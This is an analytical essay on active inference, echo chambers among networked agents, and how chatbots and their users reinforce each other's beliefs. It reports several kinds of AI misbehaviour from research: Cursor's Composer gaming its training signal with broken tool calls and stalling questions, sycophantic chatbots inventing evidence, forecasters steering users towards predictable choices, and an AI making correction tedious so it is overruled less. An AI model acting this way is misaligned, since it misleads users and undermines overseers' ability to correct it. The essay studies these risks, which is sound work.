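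| 1 | 2.25 to 1 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 5.1 to 1 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 25.6 to 1 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 657 to 1 | 0.998 |

After four exchanges, both are almost certain that the bridge is closed, although neither has looked at it. If each expects the other to say "closed" with the probability in the table, the surprise of hearing it falls from 0.51 nats to 0.002. Their beliefs also match exactly at every step, so by the standard of the ecosystem proposal they have reached mutual understanding. In a sense they have, but their agreement is not evidence that the bridge is closed.

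In the second test, four agents began with a strong, mistaken belief that the object was at location 1. This time they could move freely, and all of them eventually visited location 1. They still could not rule it out because their partners' messages outweighed what they saw, an effect Çatal and colleagues call self-doubt.

A simplified calculation with their sensor shows how this can happen. Suppose each agent is 95% sure the object is at location 1, or odds of 19 to 1. One agent looks and sees nothing, which is four times as likely if the object is elsewhere, so its odds should drop to 4.75 to 1. But if it also multiplies in three partners' odds of 19 to 1 each, its odds rise to more than 32,000 to 1, leaving it surer of location 1 than before it looked.

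Çatal and colleagues tested a remedy in which each agent sends only what its latest observation implies, not its previous beliefs. The neighbours in the example would then have nothing to report, and both would stay at 0.6. If the four searchers each looked at location 1 and saw nothing, their shared odds would fall from 19 to 1 in favour to about 13 to 1 against. When Çatal and colleagues repeated both tests with this method, the echo chamber and the self-doubt disappeared.

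A more general comparison covered every combination of starting positions and object locations, with five repeats of each. Agents that shared only their observations found the object about as often as agents that shared full beliefs, and both did better than agents that did not communicate or that moved at random. So sharing full beliefs, though faulty, still helps in ordinary searches. The tests that exposed its harm started the agents with the same bias. All the agents were honest, so the tests do not cover a partner that misreports what it sees.

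### Counting evidence once

Wu, Imani and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Fusion and Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Robot Active Inference*, measured how much double-counting evidence harms teams of simulated robots. In their method, the team counts its shared belief once, and each robot adds only the evidence it has gathered since the last exchange. The team then reaches the same belief as one robot with all the data would.

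In one test, rovers had to judge which rocks were worth sampling. Half the rocks were good, but the rovers began by giving each only an 18% chance of being good. When they double-counted, their final beliefs had an accuracy of 0.72. The correction raised accuracy to 0.95 and the team's score from 26.5 to 30.9. When the rovers began with the right odds, the correction did not change the score. As in Çatal and colleagues' search task, double counting did the most damage when everyone started with the same mistake.

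In another test, three robots mapped a simulated field of measurements. Double counting at least tripled the precision of their shared belief at every exchange, whatever they had observed, so after five exchanges it would be at least 243 times its starting value. The robots concluded that they had little left to learn and stopped exploring. Their mapping error was 0.727, compared with 0.330 for a team that counted correctly. Curiosity may therefore not keep predictive agents from settling into a routine, because it depends on an agent's own estimate of what it doesn't know, and that estimate is too low when the agent is falsely confident.

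The exact method requires robots to know which beliefs they already have in common. People seldom remember where they heard something, so a more cautious rule may suit them better. Wu and colleagues tried one that gave each robot's new evidence a third of its normal weight. When the robots also coordinated their routes, this rule did almost as well as the exact method, with an error of 0.134 against 0.129. *Resilient-Native and Intelligent Next-Generation Wireless Systems* (2025) proposes another cautious rule, in which neighbours in a network take the geometric mean of their beliefs. The neighbours with the rumour would then stay at 0.6, but the three birds would also stay at 80%, even though their independent views justify 98%.

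Neither accounting method can correct a shared model that is wrong. Wu and colleagues also tested the mapping robots on real temperatures from 53 sensors in a laboratory, which their model fitted poorly. The coordinated team had an error of 0.354, compared with 0.292 for robots that divided the area among themselves without using the model to decide where to look. The ecosystem proposal relies on a shared model so that members can understand each other, but they would also share that model's errors.

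### How beliefs spread through a population

People choose whom to listen to, which is a second route to echo chambers. In *Epistemic Communities under Active Inference*, Albarracin, Demekas and colleagues (2022) simulated a Twitter-like social network where agents support one of two incompatible ideas. At each step, an agent chooses whose posts to read. It assumes that those who agree with it provide better information, and it forms a habit of returning to the same sources. The agents formed echo chambers, and once they were certain enough, it was very hard to change their minds. They were curious throughout, but each judged the value of a source using its own model, which included this assumption about agreement.

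Kastel, Hesp and colleagues (2023), in *Small steps for mankind*, treat culture as a convergence of beliefs. They first simulated conversations between two agents with different beliefs. The agents' beliefs merged within 18 steps when both gave high precision to what the other said, but each agent kept its own beliefs when both gave it low precision. Kastel and colleagues treat the merging as a form of generalized synchrony.

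The next simulation put 50 agents in one community. Forty-nine supported the status quo to some degree, and one held an opposing idea and fully resisted the majority's. Each day, every agent chose someone to talk to, balancing a preference for agreement against curiosity about agents whose views it did not know. The new idea spread, and the community split into two groups of roughly equal size. Beliefs became more alike within each group, and the groups stopped talking to each other. This separation lowers expected free energy for members of both groups because they mostly hear what they expect.

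Most of the population adopted the new idea when 15% of agents had a strong preference for agreement, but most kept the status quo when 85% did. Kastel and colleagues deliberately gave the ideas no content, so neither could be true or false. The model can therefore show how a population divides, but not whether most of it adopts the better idea.

Agents can also change the world that others learn from. In *Social Reality Construction via Active Inference*, Nomura and Horii (2026) simulated 14 agents in two clusters of seven, joined by a few links. The agents exchanged beliefs with their neighbours and created simple artefacts, which other agents could add to their memories and learn from. Over 5,000 steps, beliefs became more alike within each cluster and less alike between them. Three agents with links to both clusters kept beliefs between those of the two groups.

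When the agents could create things, the structure of their memories continued to match the structure of their beliefs, with a similarity of about 0.65 or more. When they could not, the similarity steadily declined. Nomura and Horii conclude that the agents projected their shared beliefs onto the world around them. If so, a newcomer who checked a group's beliefs against its surroundings would find evidence that the group itself had created. For example, if a town's planners believe nobody wants to cycle and so build no cycle paths, the town will have few cyclists, which will seem to confirm the planners' belief.

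The agents did not conform completely, however. Their objective rewarded creations that differed from what their neighbours expected, and late in the simulation individuals began to make distinctive things. This suggests that designers can preserve some variety by rewarding it directly.

### The appeal of simple stories

*The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* uses free energy to explain why some beliefs spread more easily than others. It argues that strong, simple narratives, such as "us versus them", appeal to people because such narratives greatly reduce their uncertainty about their situation. A person under pressure may trust whoever promises the most certainty. Attention then becomes a source of power, and those who already benefit from a dominant story have a reason to keep people's attention on it.

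Suppose a factory closes, and a worker considers five causes equally likely. Her uncertainty about the cause is 1.61 nats. A politician then persuades her that foreigners are to blame with probability 0.9, leaving 0.025 for each of the other four causes. Her uncertainty falls to 0.46 nats, although she has learned nothing about the factory.

The theory also implies that a false story should lose its appeal as its predictions fail, because free energy rises when a belief predicts events badly. If the foreigners leave and the factory stays closed, the worker should be surprised. But the story can survive if it makes few predictions that she can check, or if she hears about events only from people who believe it. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* makes a theoretical argument, so it offers a plausible mechanism but doesn't measure how much uncertainty contributes compared with, say,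 anger or loyalty.

The same mechanism could affect an AI that tries to lower people's surprise. A tidy explanation would usually lower a worried user's surprise more than an honest list of five possibilities, at least until events contradicted it.

### Do shared beliefs bring shared goals?

Friston and colleagues expect shared goals to emerge from shared narratives, which come from shared generative models. Roman Leventov goes further in *Goal alignment without alignment on epistemology, ethics, and science is futile*. If people and AI systems agreed on the facts, science and how to reason, including about ethics, they should arrive at the same predictions and plans. Agreement on goals would then "take care of itself". Without that agreement, Leventov argues, asking an AI to make people happy is a gamble, because the result depends on what the AI thinks happiness is, how it would detect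 happiness and whose happiness it would count.

The claim is true of many disputes. If a medical AI withholds a drug because it wrongly believes a patient is allergic to it, correcting the belief ends the conflict.

One reader objected that two identical copies of an agent would have to compete if there were only enough food for one. Leventov accepted this as "a valid caveat". The copies have the same model, and both prefer "I get the food", but "I" refers to a different agent in each case. Shared beliefs do not remove this kind of conflict and can even make it sharper. For example, if a fox and a hare both know where the gap in the hedge is, the fox can wait there for the hare.

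Wu and colleagues' robots had a mild version of this problem even though they were on the same team. Two robots collected apples from sites where the first to arrive took the apple. When they planned separately, their shared beliefs and preferences led them to the same site in 82% of rounds. When one announced its plan and the other planned around it, this fell to 34%.

In *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence*, Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor (2021) gave agents theory of mind and goal alignment as two separate abilities. Two agents moved around a ring of 60 cells that contained one food source they both wanted and one that each wanted for itself. Each ability improved the pair's overall performance, particularly when what was best for an agent was also best for the pair. Kaufmann and colleagues had to add goal alignment separately, which is a reason to doubt that it follows from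 knowing what a partner believes. The selfish players in the Prisoner's Dilemma are a further reason, since they forecast each other well and still defected.

Leventov could reply that full agreement includes ethics. If the two copies both accept that they should draw lots for the food, they need not fight. But then the rule about drawing lots settles the conflict, and two agents could agree on every fact about the food without accepting that rule. The claim is also easy to misread in active inference, because a generative model contains preferences as well as forecasts. Two agents that share the whole model, including an impartial view of who should get what, share goals almost by definition, but agents that share only the forecasts may have different goals.

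### One AI in millions of conversations

None of these simulations includes an AI that talks with millions of people without adjusting to them, so we can only infer its likely effects from the simpler cases. The closest is the simulation by Kastel and colleagues in which about half the population eventually adopted the idea of a single resistant agent. They did not compare this agent with a dissenter who could be persuaded, so we don't know how much its resistance mattered.

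Suppose people's preferred dinner times range from five to nine o'clock, and everyone uses the same AI, which favours seven. If each person moves 1% of the remaining distance towards seven each day, the four-hour range shrinks to about six minutes after a year. Each person would notice only a slow change in their own habits, and only someone who compared many people would see the loss of variety.

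Making the AI responsive would not necessarily help. If it moved towards its users' average preference, they would have some collective influence over where they ended up but would become just as alike. To preserve their differences, the AI would have to adapt to each person separately. If it met each person halfway, the range would settle at two hours, from six to eight.

Agreeing on dinner times may do little harm, and agreeing on a fact can do a lot of good if the AI is right. But relying on a single source removes the main advantage of pooling beliefs. Suppose five friends each have a 20% chance of being wrong about whether a mushroom is safe to eat. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong only about 6% of the time. If all five ask the same AI, which is also wrong 20% of the time, and repeat its answer, the vote is wrong 20% of the time. Anyone who treats the five matching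 answers as independent will also be far too confident in them.

The AI can be misled in the same way. If its makers train the next version on what people write, and people have been repeating the previous version's answers, the AI will treat its own output as new evidence. Its confidence could then grow as the neighbours' did, but with millions of people repeating its beliefs back to it instead of one. A chatbot and a single user who confirm each other's beliefs can form a similar loop.

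Several things could slow these effects. People also learn from direct experience, and someone who becomes ill after eating a mushroom has evidence that did not come from the AI. People can use competing systems, although these will share errors if their makers train them on similar data. Some people may refuse to listen to the AI, as the separate groups in the simulated community did. This would preserve variety but divide the population.

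Friston and colleagues recognize part of the danger. They argue that shared intelligence can emerge only from people and machines with different experiences, and they want to avoid losing a healthy diversity of perspectives. They also warn of abuses of power and say that some combination of social policies, regulation and ethical norms will probably be necessary. But they describe each member's aim as making the world as predictable as possible, and a member can achieve this by agreeing with everyone else.

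Their requirement that every message be labeled with its origin may be the most practical safeguard. It would let a receiver count a thousand repetitions of one AI's answer as a single piece of evidence. For this to work with people, they would have to pass on the label when they repeat the answer to a friend, and the AI would have to report what it observed separately from what it already believed.

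## Language models and their users as coupled predictors

The simulated agents in these networks lower free energy because researchers built them to. Companies build chatbots differently, so any incentive to make users predictable has to come from their training. The first stage of training adjusts a language model to lower the average surprise of each token (a word or part of a word) given the ones before it. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) argue in *Predictive Minds* that this already makes language models an unusual kind of active-inference agent.

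### Text as perception and action

Kulveit and colleagues compare a language model's training to perception. People's writing reflects the world, so a model that predicts it well has to learn a good deal about the world. They use the comparison to explain hallucination, in which a model presents falsehoods as fact. A person senses one place at one time, whereas training on the internet is more like overhearing conversations that jump every few minutes between years, places and speakers. Someone who learned about the world that way might find fantasy as real as current affairs.

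A language model's output counts as its action. People publish the text, carry out plans they asked the model for and pick up ideas from what it writes, and other software acts on the output. All of this changes the world, including the text that future models will learn from.

The models of 2023 lacked a tight loop from action to perceived effect. A person who moves a hand sees it move at once, but developers trained a new generation of models only about once a year, and little of what the old generation had caused reached the new one. Kulveit and colleagues foresaw three ways for the loop to close, from loosest to tightest:

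- developers train new models on web text that includes the output of earlier ones;
- they fine-tune new versions on users' conversations with old versions;
- they update a model continuously from its own outputs and users' responses.

They expected commercial pressure to push developers along this list. They predicted that as the loop tightened, models would learn to lower prediction error by changing the world to fit their predictions, even if nobody tried to make them more like agents.

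An earlier essay, *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, describes how this might happen. Suppose a model finds a good way to explain a formula, and users learn the explanation and repeat it in papers and blogs. If the next model has the same internal computation, training on those papers and blogs will reinforce it. Training could therefore favour computations that make the world's text more like what they produce, without the model having any goals.

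### How much of the loop has closed

Part of the feedback loop between a language model's outputs and its inputs operates within every conversation. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Filan (2024) pointed out that each token a model produces becomes part of the input for its next prediction. Kulveit largely agreed but compared this to short-term memory, because the experience does not update the model.

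Agents have widened this inner loop. A coding agent can change a program, run a test and read the result before its next step. Daily Dose of Data Science reports that Cursor's coding agent, Composer, developed a habit of writing and running tests while training on simulated computers that developers can reset. Agents that work on computers can therefore act and observe the results during training as well as in use.

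Memory extends the loop from one conversation to the next. Many chatbots now keep notes about their users, and some users have supplied the memory themselves. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked a chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted the message into many new conversations.

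The loosest of the three training routes was already in use in 2024. Kulveit told Filan that other companies' models often identified themselves as ChatGPT, as one would expect if they had been trained on text by or about ChatGPT. The second route is also in use, according to *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), which describes developers training models on the preferences of people whom earlier models have influenced.

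In March 2026, Cursor opened the tightest feedback loop between users and its Composer model. The company turns users' reactions into a training signal and can release an updated model every five hours. Cursor says it uses real people because the person directing the agent is much harder to simulate than a computer. According to daily.dev's summary of the company's account, Composer's edits persisted 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The model also learned to game the signal by making broken tool calls to avoid negative rewards and asking unnecessary questions to put off edits.

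The loop that Kulveit and colleagues described has closed for at least this product, but Composer is trained on reward rather than on how well it predicts its users. Whether changing people improves such a system's score depends on its training objective.

### Three training signals

The first training signal comes from predicting fixed text. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a person trying to predict what an old manuscript said, who might phone a librarian in Oxford and ask. GPT, the family of models behind ChatGPT, only predicts the text. Even if a model could make phone calls, it could not lower its training loss by changing the manuscript, because the text in its training data is already fixed. Training on fixed text therefore does not reward a model for changing people.

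The essay's example of the formula doesn't contradict this. Suppose that 1% of texts about the formula used the explanation before chatbots spread it, and 20% use it afterwards (the numbers are invented). For a model that has learned the new frequency, the surprise of the explanation falls from 4.61 nats to 1.61. But a rival company's first model, which has never influenced anyone, gains just as much from training on the same texts. The texts have moved towards the old model's output, and later models will probably repeat the explanation, but no step of training has rewarded a model for causing the change.

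The second signal is human approval. After the first stage of training, people rate a model's answers, and further training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) explains why this produces sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users and praising them. People tend to prefer information that supports what they already believe, so raters reward answers that validate their views. In one study the paper cites, training meant to make chatbots more empathetic also made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories and confirm users' mistakes.

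Approval rewards pleasing people, which is different from making them predictable. A rater may give a high score to a joke she did not expect, and a chatbot that flatters a novelist may encourage her to write stranger books. But approval can reward changing people when training counts their later ratings, as in the case of Bob and the conspiracy theories. Composer's signal has a similar weakness. If a programmer becomes too tired or too dependent to correct bad edits, more edits will persist and the programmer will complain less, just as if the edits had improved.

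The third signal is the accuracy of predictions that affect what they predict. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a hospital deciding which patients need extra care. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without it and a 20% chance with it. The hospital asks an AI for both forecasts, chooses the better option and scores the AI on the forecast for that option. If both forecasts are accurate, the patient gets the care, and the AI's average surprise at the outcome is 0.50 nats. If the AI instead forecasts that care would make death slightly more likely, while keeping the other forecast accurate, the hospital withholds care. The AI then gets a better score, with an average surprise of only 0.33 nats, because death without care is more certain (90%) than survival with it (80%).

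A chatbot scored on how well it predicted its user's replies would have the same incentive. If it asked a man what he would like to do on Saturday, and he was equally likely to give any of eight answers, its average surprise would be 2.08 nats. If it asked whether to book the usual restaurant, and he said yes 95% of the time, its average surprise would be 0.20 nats. It could improve its score further by narrowing his habits first, as the kitchen AI could with the four dishes.

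Hudson tested the incentive in a small simulation with eight possible actions and outcomes. A simulated user chose an action using a neural network's forecasts, and training accounted for how the forecasts changed that choice. The network became more accurate about whichever action the user took, because it steered the user towards actions that were easier to predict. It became less accurate about the actions overall, and the user's benefit levelled off early. When Hudson took a network that had learned to steer and kept training it without counting its influence on the choice, it steered the user less. Hudson compares this condition to training on historical data, so the experiment also supports the distinction between the first signal and the third.

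Changing the scoring rule does not easily solve the problem. *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld et al., 2023) shows that when a forecast influences the outcome, the report with the best expected score generally differs from what the forecaster believes. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves a further impossibility result but also identifies two solutions. Hudson's remedy is to have two forecasters compete and to score each by how far it beats the other. An easy-to-predict outcome helps both equally, so neither gains by bringing one about.

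Training in Hudson's simulation deliberately rewarded influence, but Hudson lists ways the incentive could also arise by accident. For example, a model might search for the forecast with the best expected score, or developers might repeatedly keep whichever of several models predicted best in deployment. These mechanisms are plausible, but the simulation does not show that any of them has occurred in a chatbot.

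### How flattery can produce certainty

Approval can do harm without any reward for predictability. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a user who reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule but does not know that the chatbot flatters. The user wants to know which of two claims is true, such as whether vaccines are safe, and begins with even odds. Each round has four steps:

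1. The user voices one of the two opinions, with a probability equal to her current belief in it.
2. The chatbot looks at two new pieces of evidence, each of which points to the truth 60% of the time.
3. The chatbot either reports one piece at random or flatters her, by giving whichever reply will most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced. It makes up the evidence if necessary.
4. The user updates her belief as if the chatbot were impartial.

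Each reply multiplies the user's odds on the claim it supports by 1.5, so only 12 more replies for one claim than for the other will move her confidence from 50% to more than 99%. The chatbot supports whatever she says and has no goal of convincing her of anything, but an early run of support for one claim makes her more likely to voice that claim again.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each rate of flattery and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened half the time with one that always flattered. Even a chatbot that flattered in 10% of its replies produced this false certainty significantly more often than an impartial one. They cite a 2025 estimate that put the rate of flattery for leading models at 50–70%.

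Two remedies helped but did not solve the problem. A chatbot that could report only true evidence still misled some users by choosing which truths to tell. Users who knew that a chatbot might flatter them were much safer, and safer still when it flattered them most of the time, because they could then detect it, but moderate flattery still misled some of them. For these informed users, selective truth was more dangerous than made-up evidence, probably because it is harder to notice.

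The simulated user hears about the subject only from the chatbot. A real person can ask a doctor or a friend, so the simulation probably overstates the danger for people with other sources. It better fits someone who has withdrawn from other people and spends most of the day talking to a chatbot.

### Nineteen people and 390,447 messages

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for mutual reinforcement in real conversations. They analysed chat logs containing 390,447 messages from conversations between chatbots and 19 people, many of them members of a support group, who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. Moore and colleagues report in a companion study of the same people that about half the logs included pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half included discussions of whether the AI was sentient. More than 70%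 of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic.

Mehta and colleagues used a language model to label whether each message endorsed a delusion. It labeled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as doing so. They then fitted a statistical model in which each message that endorses a delusion makes later ones more likely, with an effect that fades over time and can run along four paths. The table gives these effects in log-odds, where an increase of 0.69 doubles the odds that a message endorses a delusion.

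| Path of influence | Initial strength (log-odds) | Half-life (turns) | Average influence across messages (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while its effect on them was weaker but lasted longer. The largest average influence was the chatbot's on itself, and once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so. *Predictive Minds* points out that a language model's output becomes part of its input and that the model may not distinguish the two, which could explain this pattern. Ordinary text prediction explains it equally well, because people who have just written one mystical paragraph usually write another.

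Mehta and colleagues tested whether the influence ran both ways by removing the path from chatbot to user from their model. This lowered the log-likelihood by about 1,494 nats, or only 0.008 nats for each of the roughly 181,000 user messages. The result is strong evidence that chatbots' messages help predict users' later ones, but on average they add little to predictions based on users' own earlier messages.

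Prediction is also weaker evidence than an experiment. An outside event, such as a sleepless week, could have affected both a user's earlier messages to the chatbot and their later ones. Mehta and colleagues could not ethically run an experiment to settle this, because it would mean trying to induce delusions. They chose people who had already come to harm, so their results don't show how common such spirals are. Among the messages they could trace to a specific model, most came from GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced.

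### Did the users become more predictable?

Neither study measured this. Chandra and colleagues tracked what the simulated user believed, and Mehta and colleagues labelled what real users wrote, which is only an indirect measure of their beliefs.

We can calculate how predictable the simulated user is, because her belief determines what she says. When she is 50% sure, the entropy of her next opinion is 0.69 nats. When she is 99% sure, it is 0.06 nats. She has become far easier to predict, but the chatbot is not rewarded for this. An impartial chatbot that leads her to 99% confidence in the truth makes her equally predictable, so we cannot tell from her predictability whether the chatbot has informed or deluded her.

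The 19 real users could count as predictable or unpredictable, depending on what the prediction is based on. A man who writes about his delusion every day may be easy to predict from his earlier messages, but a claim to have discovered faster-than-light travel is improbable under a model of ordinary conversation. A chatbot that tried to keep its users close to what most people write would have had a reason to steer him back to everyday subjects. This is one reason not to treat flattery as evidence that chatbots minimize free energy. A simpler explanation for the flattery is that people rated flattering answers more highly.

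Qiu and colleagues came closer to measuring predictability by analysing how varied users' messages were in 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over a year. Their main measure covered concepts related to morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. The trend also turned downward each time the site switched to a newer version of a model, which fits the idea that models trained on recent human data feed people's ideas back to them. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of variety pointed to a loss after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

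Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. A population can become less varied while each person remains hard to predict, and people may simply have begun using the newer versions for different tasks.

Their theory gives a stronger reason for concern. It applies the double counting that misled the networked agents to one AI that learns from many people and broadcasts the result. If the number of people, multiplied by the AI's trust in each person and by each person's trust in the AI, exceeds 1, the group is certain to settle on a false estimate. With 100 people, this happens if each side gives the other's stated confidence slightly more than a tenth of its full weight. But the theorem assumes that people never discover the double counting, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking works against it.

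A direct test of whether a chatbot makes a user more predictable would measure how well a frozen copy of a language model, with no access to earlier conversations, predicts her messages over time. If researchers used the chatbot itself, its predictions might improve only because it had more information about her. If the frozen copy's predictions improved, she would have changed. Researchers would also need a comparison group, because people's habits change for other reasons. Even then, they would have to check whether she was better off, since someone who learns to write clear instructions also becomes easier to predict.

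### Does the label add anything?

A sceptic could describe everything in these studies without active inference. Approval ratings reward flattery, and a user who trusts a biased source becomes too confident. Cursor trains its agent by reinforcement learning, and Hudson derives the incentive to steer people from the rules for scoring forecasts, without referring to free energy.

Kulveit concedes much of this, telling Filan that the equations of active inference can be read as reinforcement learning with added terms for information, and that preferring the active-inference view may be partly a matter of taste. The earlier essay likewise offers readers who dislike the terminology an alternative description, an "emergent control loop" between the model and the world.

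In the same interview, Kulveit argues for keeping the label because the first stage of a language model's training has no reward, so it is awkward to describe as reinforcement learning. Active inference also draws attention to systems without prior preferences. Kulveit says these would by default try to make their surroundings more predictable. He agrees that a language model that has only learned to predict text has no equivalent of an animal's built-in preferences, but suggests that later training partly supplies one by fixing the model's expectations of what a helpful assistant would say.

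Filan doubts that these expectations go very deep. Developers can remove a large model's safety training for less than $100, which would be surprising if that training had given the model something as basic as an animal's need for warmth.

The sceptic's account is enough to explain the systems and studies described here, and it usefully directs attention to what companies reward. But *Predictive Minds* makes one further prediction, that closing the loop will teach models to change the world even if their only objective is to predict text. The paper is theoretical and does not test this. Researchers could test it by training several generations of a small model purely on text, with each generation learning from what readers wrote after talking to the previous one. A second line of models would learn from text by people who had never used a language model. If the first line became steadily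 better at changing what readers wrote, that would support the prediction. If the readers' text only drifted towards the phrases the models use most, feedback alone would explain the change.

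## Designs that ask people, or bind the agent to norms

The incentives in chatbots arose without anyone designing them. Some researchers hope to avoid such incentives by building AI on active inference from the start. Their designs would have beliefs that people can read, ask users what they want, or follow built-in rules. Other researchers would directly limit how much an AI may change people. Most of this work is still theory or simulation.

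### Beliefs in plain language

Wen (2025), in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, makes the broadest safety claim. Older active-inference agents store their beliefs and preferences as tables of numbers, which are hard to interpret. Wen, who works at IBM, proposes agents that write them as sentences and use a language model to reason about them. Each agent would keep four kinds of statement:

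- how the state of the world affects what it observes;
- what its actions cause;
- what it prefers to observe;
- what it assumes at the start of a task.

The agents would form a hierarchy. Preferences would pass down from human values at the top, and reports of prediction errors would pass up. Errors could not spread beyond a lower-level agent without approval from above, and several agents could check an important decision. The starting instructions would include safety constraints that no agent could change. An agent that adopted a new goal along the way, such as gaining resources, would have to write it down as an extension of its core preferences.

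This could stop openly planned manipulation. If the kitchen AI wrote "persuade her to expect coffee, because there is no tea", a person could read the sentence and delete it. But the safeguard works only if the sentences determine what the AI does. Wen warns that under a rival approach, models may learn to produce safe-sounding answers that don't match their behaviour, and the same could happen here.

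Another advantage, according to Wen, is that these agents try to minimize surprise and keep a "stable, predictable world model". But Murray-Smith and colleagues note that agents, like animals, may work to change their surroundings to make their own future more predictable and controllable, and an AI's surroundings include people.

Wen expects that the drive to minimize surprise will make an AI responsive to correction. Suppose a man overrules his AI on one request in five, and the AI cannot tell which one. Its average surprise is 0.50 nats, and this would fall to 0.06 if he overruled it only once in a hundred requests. The AI could achieve that by learning what he wants, or by making the process of overruling it so tedious that he seldom bothers. Minimizing surprise therefore favours fewer corrections, even if the AI responds badly to the ones it gets.

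How the agents divide work could add to the problem. Wen suggests that higher-level agents may prefer subordinates with a record of low free energy. Suppose one customer-service agent lets people describe their problems freely, while another makes them choose from a short menu. The second agent's customers are easier to predict, so it would get more work, even if neither agent had planned to restrict anyone.

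Wen has not built the system and calls its predicted behaviour hypothetical. The proposed tests would use a set of abstract puzzles and also measure how agents respond to feedback and whether their preferences drift. The puzzles involve no people whose habits an AI could narrow, so good results would not show that the design is safe around people.

### A counsellor whose world is a client

The PUMA system comes closer to testing that, because the hidden state it models is a person's state of mind. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Know You Before You Speak*, built it to practise motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that draws out people's own reasons for change. Clients fall into three stages: not considering a change, considering it and preparing for it. At each turn, PUMA estimates the client's stage, predicts how different replies would affect it and chooses a reply by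 expected free energy. The preferred outcome is a client who is ready to change, so the system's purpose is to shape the client.

PUMA brought 75.9% of simulated clients to the preparation stage, compared with 52% for the best rival. With a different underlying language model, the figures were 83% and 59%. The percentages are consistent with a group of 29 clients, so PUMA's lead in the first test was about seven clients. Another language model rated PUMA's replies higher than human counsellors' for respecting the client's expertise and choices.

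The simulated clients become more ready to change when the counsellor raises beliefs, motives or plans listed in their profiles. The results therefore show that PUMA can find these and use them. Luo and colleagues did not test PUMA on live clients, so the results don't show whether a real client would welcome this.

PUMA's formula also simplifies expected free energy in a way that can favour making people predictable. The information-gain part is normally the agent's uncertainty before the client answers minus its uncertainty afterwards. The formula omits the first quantity and scores only the uncertainty that remains. Luo and colleagues justify this by saying that the omitted quantity varies little between actions.

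That may not hold when some replies change the client much more than others. Suppose an open question leaves the client equally likely to be in either of two stages, and the answer identifies the right one 90% of the time. Pressing for a promise instead has a 97% chance of putting the client in a known stage, and the client's "yes" reveals nothing more.

| Counsellor's reply | Uncertainty before the answer (nats) | Uncertainty after the answer (nats) | Information gained (nats) |
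|---|---|---|---|
| Asks an open question | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Presses for a promise | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0 |

On this part of the score, the full formula favours the open question because it yields more information, while the shortened formula favours pressing for a promise because that leaves less uncertainty. Luo and colleagues do not report whether PUMA ever made this kind of choice, and because PUMA works by prompting language models, its behaviour may not follow the formula exactly. But the example shows how a small approximation can introduce an incentive to make someone predictable, even in a system meant to help. Restoring the missing term would remove this particular incentive, though PUMA would still be trying to change the client.

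### A robot arm that asks before it moves

An AI that starts by asking what a person wants has less need to guess. *Active Inference for Interaction-Mediated Control of a High-Dimensional Robotic Arm* tests this idea in a simulation. A simulated user wants a robot arm to touch two of four discs at the same time but can communicate only by approving or rejecting proposed movements. One program, the broker, asks the questions, while another controls the arm. The broker starts by giving each of the six possible pairs of discs the same probability. Each cycle then has four steps:

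1. The controller generates 32 or 64 possible movements.
2. The broker shows the user the movement whose answer should reveal most about the wanted pair.
3. The user approves or rejects it, and the broker updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.
4. The broker tells the controller how likely the user is to want each disc, and the controller makes a new plan and moves briefly.

The researchers ran 576 episodes with arms of three to six links. They ran another 576 in which the controller knew the right pair from the start. The arm succeeded in 73.4% of episodes when it had to ask and in 97.9% when it did not.

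| Links in the arm | Success when the controller knew the pair | Success when the broker had to ask | Broker's best guess was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 67% | 29% |
| 4 | 100% | 77% | 47% |
| 5 | 97% | 72% | 25% |
| 6 | 95% | 78% | 17% |

The six-link arm had the highest success rate of the arms that had to ask, even though its broker's best guess was no better than chance. It could succeed even when the guess was wrong, because touching the wrong discs carried no penalty and it had to touch the right pair only for a moment. A controller that gave all four discs equal weight might have done nearly as well. The study did not include one, so we can't tell how much the questions helped.

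The study also cannot reveal an incentive to change the user. The user's chosen pair stays the same throughout each episode, whatever the broker shows, so a broker rewarded for changing the user's goal could not do so and would look as harmless as one without that reward. No real people took part, and the simulated user answers using the same response model that the broker assumes.

With a real person, the broker could change what they want without recognising that it had. Suppose a woman wants the red and blue discs, but starts to prefer the green one after seeing it in many previews. The broker assumes that her goal never changes, so it would treat her new answers as evidence that she had wanted green all along. *Constructive Alignment* reviews research in which the way people are asked affects what they say they prefer. For example, they favour a medical treatment more when they hear its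 survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate.

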